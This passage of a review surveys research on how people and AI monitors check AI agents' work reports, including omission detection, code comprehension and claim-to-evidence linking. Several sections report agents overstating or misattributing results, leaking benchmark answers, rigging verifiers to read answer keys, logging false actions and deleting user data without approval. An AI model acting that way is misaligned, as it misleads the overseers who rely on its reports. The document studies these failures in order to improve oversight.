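Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than how any real product performs.

Skitka's students could check the computer more easily than a developer can, because the gauges were on the same screen as the computer's announcements. A developer has to open the log and find the relevant line, so a developer will probably check less often.

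### Readers of AI-written text

Doctors who review AI drafts are in a position closer to that of people reading an AI's report on its work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages with planted mistakes and caught only a quarter to a third of the mistakes.

The doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, which is unexpected if omissions are especially hard to notice. This may be because doctors already know what a message to a patient should contain, and the bicycle and fault-tree experiments suggest that this kind of knowledge helps. But they did badly on both kinds of mistake, so expertise didn't make their review reliable.

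An AI-written record should be easier to check when the reader was present for the events it describes. In *One note in three* (2026), the same team audited 565 notes by three commercial products that listen to a doctor's consultations and write them up. They confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of the notes, most commonly missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. The doctor who signs such a note knows there was no examination but still has to notice the false sentence. The team argues that this final check is relied on too heavily.

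People outside medicine may not check the sources behind a summary at all. *First Impressions* (2026) cites evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links that follow it. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), summaries that stressed the benefits or the harms of something shifted readers' attitudes towards it, and some participants who had been shown an AI summary reported seeing none. The label was in small type, and the paper suggests that readers who knew little about AI may have mistaken the summary for ordinary content.

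Other results suggest that readers are often right to rely on AI text, or are already wary of it. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) covers 41,331 summaries of news articles by three web browsers. The articles fully supported 82.8% of the sentences, and most of the rest were imprecise rather than invented. The researchers conclude that the summaries are more accurate than widely feared. The summaries they examined by hand averaged about ten sentences, so a typical one would contain one or two that the article doesn't fully support. The 82.8% figure doesn't account for omissions.

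*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Reviewers often rated the drafts as good as doctors' own replies or better, but in real clinics doctors seldom used them, and edited nearly all the ones they used. Doctors may have distrusted the drafts too much, or they may have had good reason not to use them, since the drafts were longer than their own replies and did not reliably save time. Heavy editing also doesn't prove that doctors checked the drafts carefully, because a doctor can rewrite the tone of a message without noticing that a warning is missing.

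Nobody seems to have tested developers or researchers in the same way, by planting omissions in agents' work reports and counting how many they notice, so the evidence on doctors is probably the best guide available. Developers may do worse, because they may know little about how an agent did the task they delegated, whereas doctors usually know the patient.

### Warnings, incentives and checklists

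Skitka's team also tested several remedies, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. They told some students they could check the computer's instructions against the gauges and told others they must. They taught a third group about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
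|---|---|
| Students could check | 3.84 |
| Students must check | 3.31 |
| Students learned about the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the lesson about the errors made a reliable difference; the "Verify" label and a second person did not help. None of the remedies reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The label was unlikely to, because it appeared only when the computer gave an instruction. A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" at the foot of a work report has a similar weakness. It may make a reader doubt the claims in the report, but it doesn't direct them to anything missing.

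Enke used a more specific reminder, a note on the decision screen telling participants to pay attention to the numbers they could not see, and it cut neglect by about half. The reminder had the advantage that everyone knew something was hidden and could work out roughly what. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) points out that such reminders are difficult in practice because somebody has to know that information is missing and alert the reader.

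The evidence on incentives is mixed. Enke's participants ignored the hidden numbers even though they were paid for accuracy, but he did not compare them with unpaid participants, so payment may have helped somewhat. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in a study by Mosier and colleagues. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors. But they may have been more careful people to begin with, so this doesn't show that a company could get the same result by assigning responsibility for an agent's work.

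The most promising remedy for omissions is to go through a full list of what matters before judging a report, as the students with the nine-feature list did before rating the car. A list also helps AI checkers, which often miss omissions too. Fox and colleagues gave language models pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one mistake. The models scored the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered information, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the request or having several models vote did not fix this.

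Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. Another, which named the missing fact, flagged 24.6%, with 2.7% false alarms.

A developer could do something similar by writing down questions before opening a work report, such as which tests the agent ran, which files it skipped and which warnings the log contains. The last question would have exposed the leaked test questions in the invented experiment, because a reader who didn't find the answer in the report would have checked the log. The list covers only the kinds of problem that somebody thought to include, and it takes discipline to keep using it after fifty reports in a row turn out fine.

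## What people understand after reading an AI explanation

A developer can read an accurate, complete report of an agent's work and still understand little about the code. This becomes a problem when the code breaks and the agent can't repair it, or when a colleague asks why it works that way. Researchers have tested people's understanding in two kinds of experiment. In one, people learned about a topic from an AI summary or from web links and then wrote about it. In the other, programmers worked with or without AI and then answered questions about the code or looked for bugs in it.

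### Learning from summaries and from web links

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes four of them. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. One group used ChatGPT to read about it and the other used Google, and then everyone wrote the advice.

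People who used ChatGPT spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things than people who searched the web. They also put less thought into the advice they wrote and felt less ownership of it. The web searchers wrote longer advice, and their texts were less similar to one another. Other people who judged advice from these experiments were less likely to adopt it when the writer had learned from an AI summary.

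Some of this could be due to differences in the information people read, rather than whether it was summarized. Two web searchers may open different sites, while ChatGPT gives similar answers to similar questions. In the second experiment, 1,979 people each typed a single query and got the same prepared information, either as a series of linked websites or as a summary in ChatGPT's style. Those who read the summary still ended up with shallower knowledge by Melumad and Yun's measures.

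The pattern was the same in another experiment, which compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview, and in a test of a ChatGPT version that linked to its sources. Only about one in four of the roughly 800 people in the ChatGPT test clicked a link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*.

The experiments are weaker evidence about knowledge than their number suggests. Melumad and Yun judged depth of knowledge from participants' own reports, their writing and other people's ratings of that writing, without testing what participants knew. Someone who writes less about a topic may know just as much. Hedrih also points out that participants were paid the same regardless of how good their advice was, so they had little reason to do more than the summary made easy. The topics were everyday ones, such as gardening and healthy living,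 and the participants were not experts reading technical material.

Samples this large can also make a small difference statistically significant. An experiment with about 990 people in each group will usually detect a difference of an eighth of a standard deviation. If the groups differed by that much, a randomly chosen web searcher would score higher than a randomly chosen summary reader only about 54% of the time.

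In *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), 91 university students researched nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT-3.5 or Google and wrote recommendations. ChatGPT reduced the students' mental effort but also the depth of their inquiry. The scientific topic makes the task closer to reading about technical work, though the model is long out of date.

All these experiments compare reading a summary with doing a search that people had time for. Developers seldom have time to read the logs behind their work reports, so they may have to choose between a shallow understanding and none.

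### Finding bugs in familiar and unfamiliar code

Bug-finding measures understanding more directly. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment that used it with 35 students, academics and professional developers at the University of Rostock. Each participant received three small Java tasks, such as working out a grade from a percentage. They wrote one program themselves, built another with the help of a chat model, and only read the description of the third task.

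The researchers then planted four bugs in each of the participant's two programs, for example by adding one to a number or reversing a condition. They planted five in a ready-made solution to the third task, which the participant had never seen. Participants did not know in advance that they would have to find bugs, so they had no reason to study the code more closely than usual.

| How the participant knew the code | Bugs found | Estimated time per bug | Finds credited to memory |
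|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote it | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 59.3% |
| Built it with a chat model | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds | 34.3% |
| Had never seen it | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | – |

People who had built a program with the chat model understood it slightly less well than one they had written themselves, and much better than the unfamiliar one. Writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting the code together evidently taught them something. In the unfamiliar code, 12.7% of the lines participants marked were false alarms, compared with 2.4% in code they had written and 3.4% in code they had built with the model.

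The chat model saved time overall on these tasks. It cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, and finding bugs afterwards took only 30 seconds longer. But participants missed one bug in five with the model, compared with one in nine without it. Each program was also only a single method. In a large project, developers return to the same code many times and would be slower and less accurate at finding bugs each time.

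A developer who delegates a feature and reads the work report is in some ways like a participant facing the unfamiliar code, because neither saw the code being written. But the developer gets an account of the solution, while the participants had only a description of the task. The experiment did not test unfamiliar code with an explanation, so it doesn't show how much of the gap a good explanation would close. The different number of bugs also makes the comparison slightly uneven.

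Pipeline Mag's *The AI Comprehension Gap Tracks Presence, Not Authorship* (2026), an article written by AI, draws the same comparison with agent users and labels it as its own inference. Its figures for the experiment match the paper, but it wrongly states that nobody has measured how well people understand code built by agents. Another team had published such a measurement four months earlier, and Oertel and colleagues describe it in the paper that the article summarises. A reader who checked only the article's figures would have missed this error.

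### Code built by agents

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. Half used an agent that edited their files, displayed every change as a diff and summarised what it had done. The others used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the program themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

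Afterwards the students answered twelve questions about their own code. They couldn't look at it, apart from the snippets in the questions.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

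Guessing would score 50% on the second question, so the agent users could barely recognise code they had submitted shortly before. That may not matter much, because the two snippets did the same thing and developers rarely need to remember which one is in the file. Not knowing what a part of the code is for is more serious. Agent users predicted the effect of a change as well as the others did, which could mean they understood how the game behaved but not how the code produced it. Balepur and colleagues also suggest those questions may have been too easy.

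The agent users had a diff and a summary, which are supposed to keep a developer informed, but they scored 67% overall, compared with 84% for the chatbot users. The experiment compared two ways of working, so it can't show whether the summaries helped. The agent users might have scored even lower without them.

The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their game, and everyone used the chatbot. The former agent users did about as well as the others. In Balepur and colleagues' analysis, the agent users gained about 18 percentage points from starting with more complete code and lost about 20 from understanding it less. Without better starting code, they would have had only the loss.

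### What agent users look at

Many agent users may not read the explanation at all. *The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) recorded eleven students during 20-minute sessions with two tools, GitHub Copilot's chat and the agent in the code editor Cursor. Students opened or read code at least once in 29% of cycles with the agent, compared with 73% with chat. A cycle runs from one prompt to the next.

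The 29% and 73% apply to students working on their own projects. On a program they had never seen, the shares were 34% with the agent and 62% with chat. Each student used one tool on their own project and the other on the unfamiliar program, so the 29% comes from five people and the 73% from six others. The general pattern is more secure, because the same students read code less often with the agent than with chat. But the researchers had asked them to let the agent make the changes, so they had less need to read the code.

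When students used the agent, their most common cycle went straight from the prompt to the running app. In 28% of cycles, they looked at neither the code nor the agent's message. Questions about how the code worked made up about 24% of prompts to the chat tool, but only 6% of prompts to the agent on the unfamiliar program and none on the students' own projects.

Schutz and colleagues did not measure comprehension, so their results show only that agent users had fewer chances to learn. They also recorded the students' brain activity and concluded that the agent made students less interested without reducing their mental load. This conclusion is tentative because the recordings for one combination of tool and project came from three people.

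### Learning a new tool with AI help

Developers who supervise agents also need to understand the tools the agents use. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how AI help affects this kind of learning. The 52 developers in the trial had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

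The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. They report an effect size of 0.738 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen developer without AI would outscore one with AI about 70% of the time.

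The group with AI wasn't significantly faster either, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not finish both. Some developers spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, a skill that a supervisor of agents needs. Developers without AI got more practice at this because they encountered a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group. Many of their errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so they had to learn the concept to fix the program. Five of the Rostock participants similarly said that their mistakes while programming had taught them where to look for the planted bugs.

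These developers were learning a library, not trying to understand a particular program. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Qiao and colleagues that is closer to the second situation. In it, 15 people worked on an existing program, and GitHub Copilot improved their performance on the tasks but not their understanding of the program.

### Whether people know how little they understand

Programmers seem to have a fair idea of how well they understand their code. At Rostock, participants rated their understanding of each program from 1 to 5 before they knew about the bug hunt. Each extra point was associated with about 20% less time per bug. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who felt they understood their code also generally scored higher on questions about it.

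This differs from the experiments on missing information, where people who had read only one side of an argument felt as well informed as those who had read both. Programmers who have just accepted 100 lines of code without reading it know they haven't read it. But the ratings were imprecise. Eighteen of the 33 Rostock participants who gave ratings rated both their programs the same, even though people generally found bugs faster in the program they had written.

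Few of them closed the gap, even though they knew about it. Ten Rostock participants admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done" and called it a problem for their future self. The agent users in Balepur and colleagues' study recognised that they understood less but still preferred the agent for new tasks. That can be sensible for a throwaway project, and 11 Rostock participants said they were happier to delegate work that was simple, unimportant or easy to check.

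### Asking why

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how the developers with AI had used it, and sorted 24 of them into six groups.

| What the developers did | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
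| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to check or fix the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the developers without AI, while the 12 in the last three averaged 33%. Asking for explanations took only a few minutes longer than delegating everything. The developers who repeatedly had the AI fix their code were the slowest and scored the lowest, since they used their questions to get the program working.

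The groups are small, and the developers chose their own methods. People who like to know how things work may ask more questions and also learn more from any method. Asking for one explanation wasn't enough to ensure that a developer understood the code, since 21 of the 25 developers whose recordings the researchers could examine asked for one at some point. Developers who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

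Balepur and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. The six agent users who asked for an explanation averaged 63.5% on the questions about their code, the lowest of any group in the analysis. (The researchers write that students who pasted the task's requirements into the prompt scored lowest, but their table lists those students at 65.4%.) The nine students who translated the requirements into technical instructions averaged 74.3%.

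The type of question may explain the disagreement. Balepur and colleagues give "First, explain the whole project" as an example of a request for an explanation, and a student can ask that without having thought about the code. Shen and Tamkin's developers often asked about something they were about to use, such as whether Trio's sleep function accepts fractions of a second. The disagreement could also be chance, because each group had so few people and some students were in several groups at once.

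Among the agent users, those whose code was shorter and had a smaller share of comments did better on the comprehension questions. Comments may help people find their way around code without replacing the need to read it. One student wrote that the comments made it easy to see where to add features, but that not having reviewed the code made it hard to understand as a whole.

### Thinking before reading

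Several results favour people who worked out part of the answer before they saw the AI's version. Students who translated the requirements into code terms had to decide roughly how the program should work. At Rostock, participants took longer to find bugs if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts, or if more of the final program came from the model. The slowdown was worst when both were true. The seven developers who asked Shen and Tamkin's assistant only about concepts wrote their own code and did about as well as people without AI.

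A developer could get some of the same benefit by predicting what a change should contain before reading the agent's explanation, then looking into any differences. None of these experiments tested prediction directly, so this is a guess based on related results.

Agent users who reviewed changes carefully also showed better understanding, though this didn't make up for having written less of the code. Those who accepted changes file by file averaged 77.7% on Balepur and colleagues' questions, while those who let changes through by sending the next prompt averaged 61.5%. The careful reviewers also knew more about web programming to begin with, but they still scored below the chatbot users' average of 84%.

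What people expect to happen afterwards may matter as much as how they read. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 people, in which letting a tool do part of the remembering improved immediate performance but lowered scores on a surprise memory test. When people had to use the tool but knew the test was coming, the loss almost disappeared.

The programmers in the Rostock and web-game experiments did not know they would be asked about their code, so their scores probably underestimate what people can learn when they expect to need the knowledge. A team could create that expectation by having developers explain an agent's change to a colleague before merging it, without looking at the work report. But remembering code is only part of understanding it, and the expectation might help less with a large change than with the simple material in a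 memory experiment.

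## Linking each claim to the diff, log or data behind it

A developer who doesn't fully understand an agent's code can still check individual statements about it, but searching a long log for each one takes too much time. Claim-level attribution removes the search by linking each statement in a summary to the exact diff, log entry or data file that supports it. The median report in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection makes four claims, so a developer who spent half a minute on each link could check it in two minutes.

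### From a claim to its record

The method has four steps:

1. Split the report into claims that can each be true or false.
2. Find the record that would support each claim.
3. Check that the record covers the same object, conditions and version as the claim.
4. Show the link beside the claim, or mark the claim as unsupported.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. For example, the plugin from Yang and colleagues' collection passed its test and then hung for the user. The test took 19 milliseconds and used a mock client in place of OpenCode, the coding tool the plugin was for.

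The output supports the claim that the plugin loads with a mock client, but not the agent's claim that it would start normally in OpenCode. A link from that claim to the output would lead to a genuine, successful test and still prove nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest a report along these lines:

> The plugin loaded in 19 milliseconds on its own, with a mock client. I have not yet tried starting it in OpenCode.

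Their collection also includes real work that the agent credited to the wrong object or version:

| What has to match | The agent's claim | What the record covers |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The error reason now appears on the card the user asked about | An edit to a list on the settings page |
| Conditions | The plugin should start normally | A test with a mock client |
| Version | The fix is "already on that PR" | A fix written more than an hour after the pull request had merged |

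Some kinds of claim are harder to link than others. Of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted, about 63% described an action, such as editing a file, and can link to the tool call that did it. Another 32% described an outcome, such as "the bug is fixed", and need a link to the action that verified it. Many of the outcome claims they checked by hand had no such action, and they propose that interfaces mark such claims for the reader. The remaining 5% described things the agent had not done, such as "I did not change the settings file", and only the whole log can support these.

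A rule that every claim needs its own direct evidence would be too strict, because it would reject many true statements. For example, one agent reported that installing a project's packages had created a file listing their exact versions. The log showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the installation succeeded, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim because a successful installation normally creates that file, but their automatic checker, FaithDetector, flagged it.

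### A ledger of 1.92 million numbers

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in autumn 2026 in which 35 laboratories tried claim-level attribution on a much larger scale. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv led it. People chose the topics and set up the hardware and budgets, but the rules asked them not to write code or edit papers. The 936 agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models that others could check by running the code. The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files behind them.

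A person who spent ten seconds on each link would need nearly six hours for one study, so software or other agents have to do most of the checking. Agents audited some of the studies by recalculating the headline findings from the saved output files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the agents reported those results accurately. It is weaker evidence that the ledger helped, because Maier does not mention any error the ledger exposed, and the experiment had no comparison group without a ledger.

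A link from a number to an output file also can't show whether the experiment that produced the file was sound. In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with an AI editor and AI referees. When the referees stopped during a credit outage, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious fault in each:

- A program that should have verified answers looked them up in the answer key.
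- A prompt gave the model the functions that it should have discovered for itself.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

In all three cases, the score in the paper could exactly match the score in the output file. Soon after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The invented experiment with the leaked test questions has the same kind of fault. Following a link from the 91.7% to its source would have confirmed the number without revealing the leak.

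The ledger could not correct interpretations either. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. Agents once plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends a service too many requests, and described the result as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

Running the code exposed more than reading the text alone did. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. The scripts overturned the headline conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. Referees who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions openly described the limitation.

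### Recording links during the work

The agents' ledger stopped at the output files, so extending it back to the code and data would help. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes that scientific agents record the history of every file they produce and link each claim to its evidence. A reader could then trace the 75% accuracy in the invented experiment back to the training data, which contained the leaked questions.

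Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, train a model to write its links while it writes its answer. Each sentence comes with a record that names a tool call, the piece of evidence in its result, and how the two are related: the sentence quotes the evidence, condenses it or infers something from it. Checks then give each link three scores of 0 or 1, which are multiplied:

link is valid = tool call exists × evidence is genuine × evidence supports the sentence

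During training, one invalid link reduces the reward for the whole answer to zero, even if the answer is right. Links passed the checks 77.5% of the time in a version trained only on examples, and 93.6% after training with this reward. The share of correct answers also rose, from 73.6% to 78.2%. The task, answering questions about images in two or three sentences, was far simpler than writing a work report.

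Checking that a tool call exists is simple, but deciding whether the evidence supports a sentence takes judgement. Yu and colleagues used a language model for part of this judgement when building their training examples. They also hid each cited piece of evidence, evaluated the answer again, and discarded the example if nothing changed, since the answer evidently did not depend on that evidence. Only 60% of the 23,655 candidate examples passed all the filters, so links a model writes for itself need checking like any other claim.

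### Reconstructing links afterwards

Most existing reports don't link claims to their evidence, so readers who want links have to trace the claims through the agent's files. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) did this by hand for 256 numbers from 18 papers. The papers came from a benchmark in which nine agents each tackled 15 open research problems, and a language model had failed 114 of the 135 papers for lack of integrity. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run, whereas commentators had tended to assume that agents invented their results.

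An obvious automatic check is to search the files for the number, but this accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. It may not catch invented ones either. Suppose a folder contains 2,000 percentages, each with one decimal place and spread evenly from 0.0 to 99.9. The chance that an invented percentage matches at least one of them is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number with the description of the result it might come from. The program uses fixed rules, not a language model, and tests each match against similar numbers nearby. Human annotators agreed that it had found the right source for 78 (92%) of the 85 numbers it certified.

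The program certified only about a quarter of the numbers, but the annotators could trace most of the others (57% in one sample and 72% in another), so treating every uncertified number as false would reject more good numbers than bad ones. A language model with the same evidence recognised more of the good numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. It would be sensible to trust the numbers the program certified and send the rest to a person, perhaps with the model's classification attached.

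*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026), which is unrelated to the 936 agents' ledger, combines the two approaches. Software copies the session log unchanged while the agent works, and a separate model groups the entries into steps and links them in a graph, with labels such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". In one demonstration, an agent added a route-finding function to a Python library, and its tests passed. The agent then looked at how the library handles missing points on a route, added a safeguard and ran a second test. In its final status, the agent mentioned one passing run, while the graph showed which test covered which behaviour.

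The copied log is dependable, but the model that draws the links can be wrong, and the same session might produce a different graph each time. Kim and colleagues keep the log visible beside the graph so that a reviewer can check the graph against it. They present two demonstrations but report no test of whether reviewers find more errors with the graph than without it.

Recording links during the work seems better for a team that controls its agents, especially if ordinary software tracks which run wrote which file. Reconstructing links afterward works with any agent that leaves complete records. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, say a full log of a test includes the instructions and tools the agent received, every action and error message, the final submission, and the grader's rules and decision. Even the instructions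 can be hard to recover, because the task, the scaffold and the model's provider may each supply some of them. Without the instructions, nobody can check an agent's claim that it did what it was asked.

The records also have to outlast the agent that made them. *Symposium* (2026) proposes that a research community keep its history separate from its agents, so it can replace an agent without losing the evidence for earlier findings.

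### What links leave out

A report can link every claim to the right evidence and still be seriously incomplete. In the invented experiment, the sentence "test accuracy rose from 71% to 75%, averaged over five runs" would link correctly to the log, but a reader who followed the link would not learn about the leak on line 143.

A reader could use the links in reverse and list the log entries that no claim cites. Line 143 would be on that list, but so would almost every other entry, because reports mention few of an agent's actions. The reader would still need a way to pick out the entries that matter.

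*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) starts from the agent's decisions instead of its claims. One of its benchmarks uses real coding sessions in which the user objected to something important, such as an agent deleting saved data that the user may have wanted to keep. An AI monitor receives the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision that needed the user's approval. For each session, the benchmark also gives the smallest set of log entries needed to establish the problem. A monitor that did this well could alert a reader to a decision the agent's report left out.

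Requiring links could also make omissions more common, because an agent can avoid unsupported claims by making fewer claims. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported adding a tooltip in seven places, when in one of them it had only imported the code. A good correction would keep the places the agent had changed and flag the unfinished one, since deleting the whole claim would also hide the useful work. Yang and colleagues suggest testing for this by giving a grader three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious, and checking that the accurate one scores best.

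TRACER's reward has a related weakness. The reward is higher when the answer cites a larger share of the tool calls, which discourages pointless searches. If developers used it for work reports, it could also discourage an agent from running checks it did not plan to report.

### Whether links make people better at checking

A link helps only if the reader follows it and judges the evidence correctly. The earlier experiment with a version of ChatGPT that cited its sources showed that people often don't follow links in AI answers. The closest evidence on agents' work comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology company's staff.

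The first study looked at how people check the agent's work using its ordinary step-by-step log. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong, most often because the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed this error, which occurred six times. In another task, a participant believed a log entry saying the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart contained two. A link to that entry would not have revealed the error, because the entry itself was false.

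In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three new designs. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A cited summary had underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots when clicked, much like claim-level attribution. A checklist showed which requirements the answer met and what the agent had assumed.

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
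|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% |

Each design came with its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Many participants who accepted wrong answers wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and others wrote that they could see evidence for the answer. Some had not opened all the screenshots when a claim had several.

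For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the checklist and linked each item to the matching text and screenshots in the log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new interface and four with the ordinary log, and half the answers were wrong. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1%) with the new interface and 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the ordinary log.

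That small gain, two extra correct judgements, came from right answers that people using the ordinary log had rejected. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. It did cut the average time for correctly spotting a wrong answer from 271 seconds to 230. It also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with an average confidence of 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 for the ordinary log.

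With 12 participants, all these differences are uncertain. Participants could also use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the differences in accuracy. Everyone used the highlighted evidence, so unused links don't explain the result. A likelier reason is that the researchers based the checklist on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. The links therefore made the agent's version easier to follow but provided no independent evidence.

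People would probably check less carefully in everyday use. One participant expected to check only some of the requirements and be glad the others were there. Another pointed out that the links let users check particular facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly.

Participants valued seeing what the agent had looked for and failed to find, and Kim and colleagues suggest making unsupported claims and unchecked files stand out. A work report could list these first, so that a reader with two minutes would learn that nobody had tried the plugin in OpenCode before reading about the test that passed. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would help people catch more errors.
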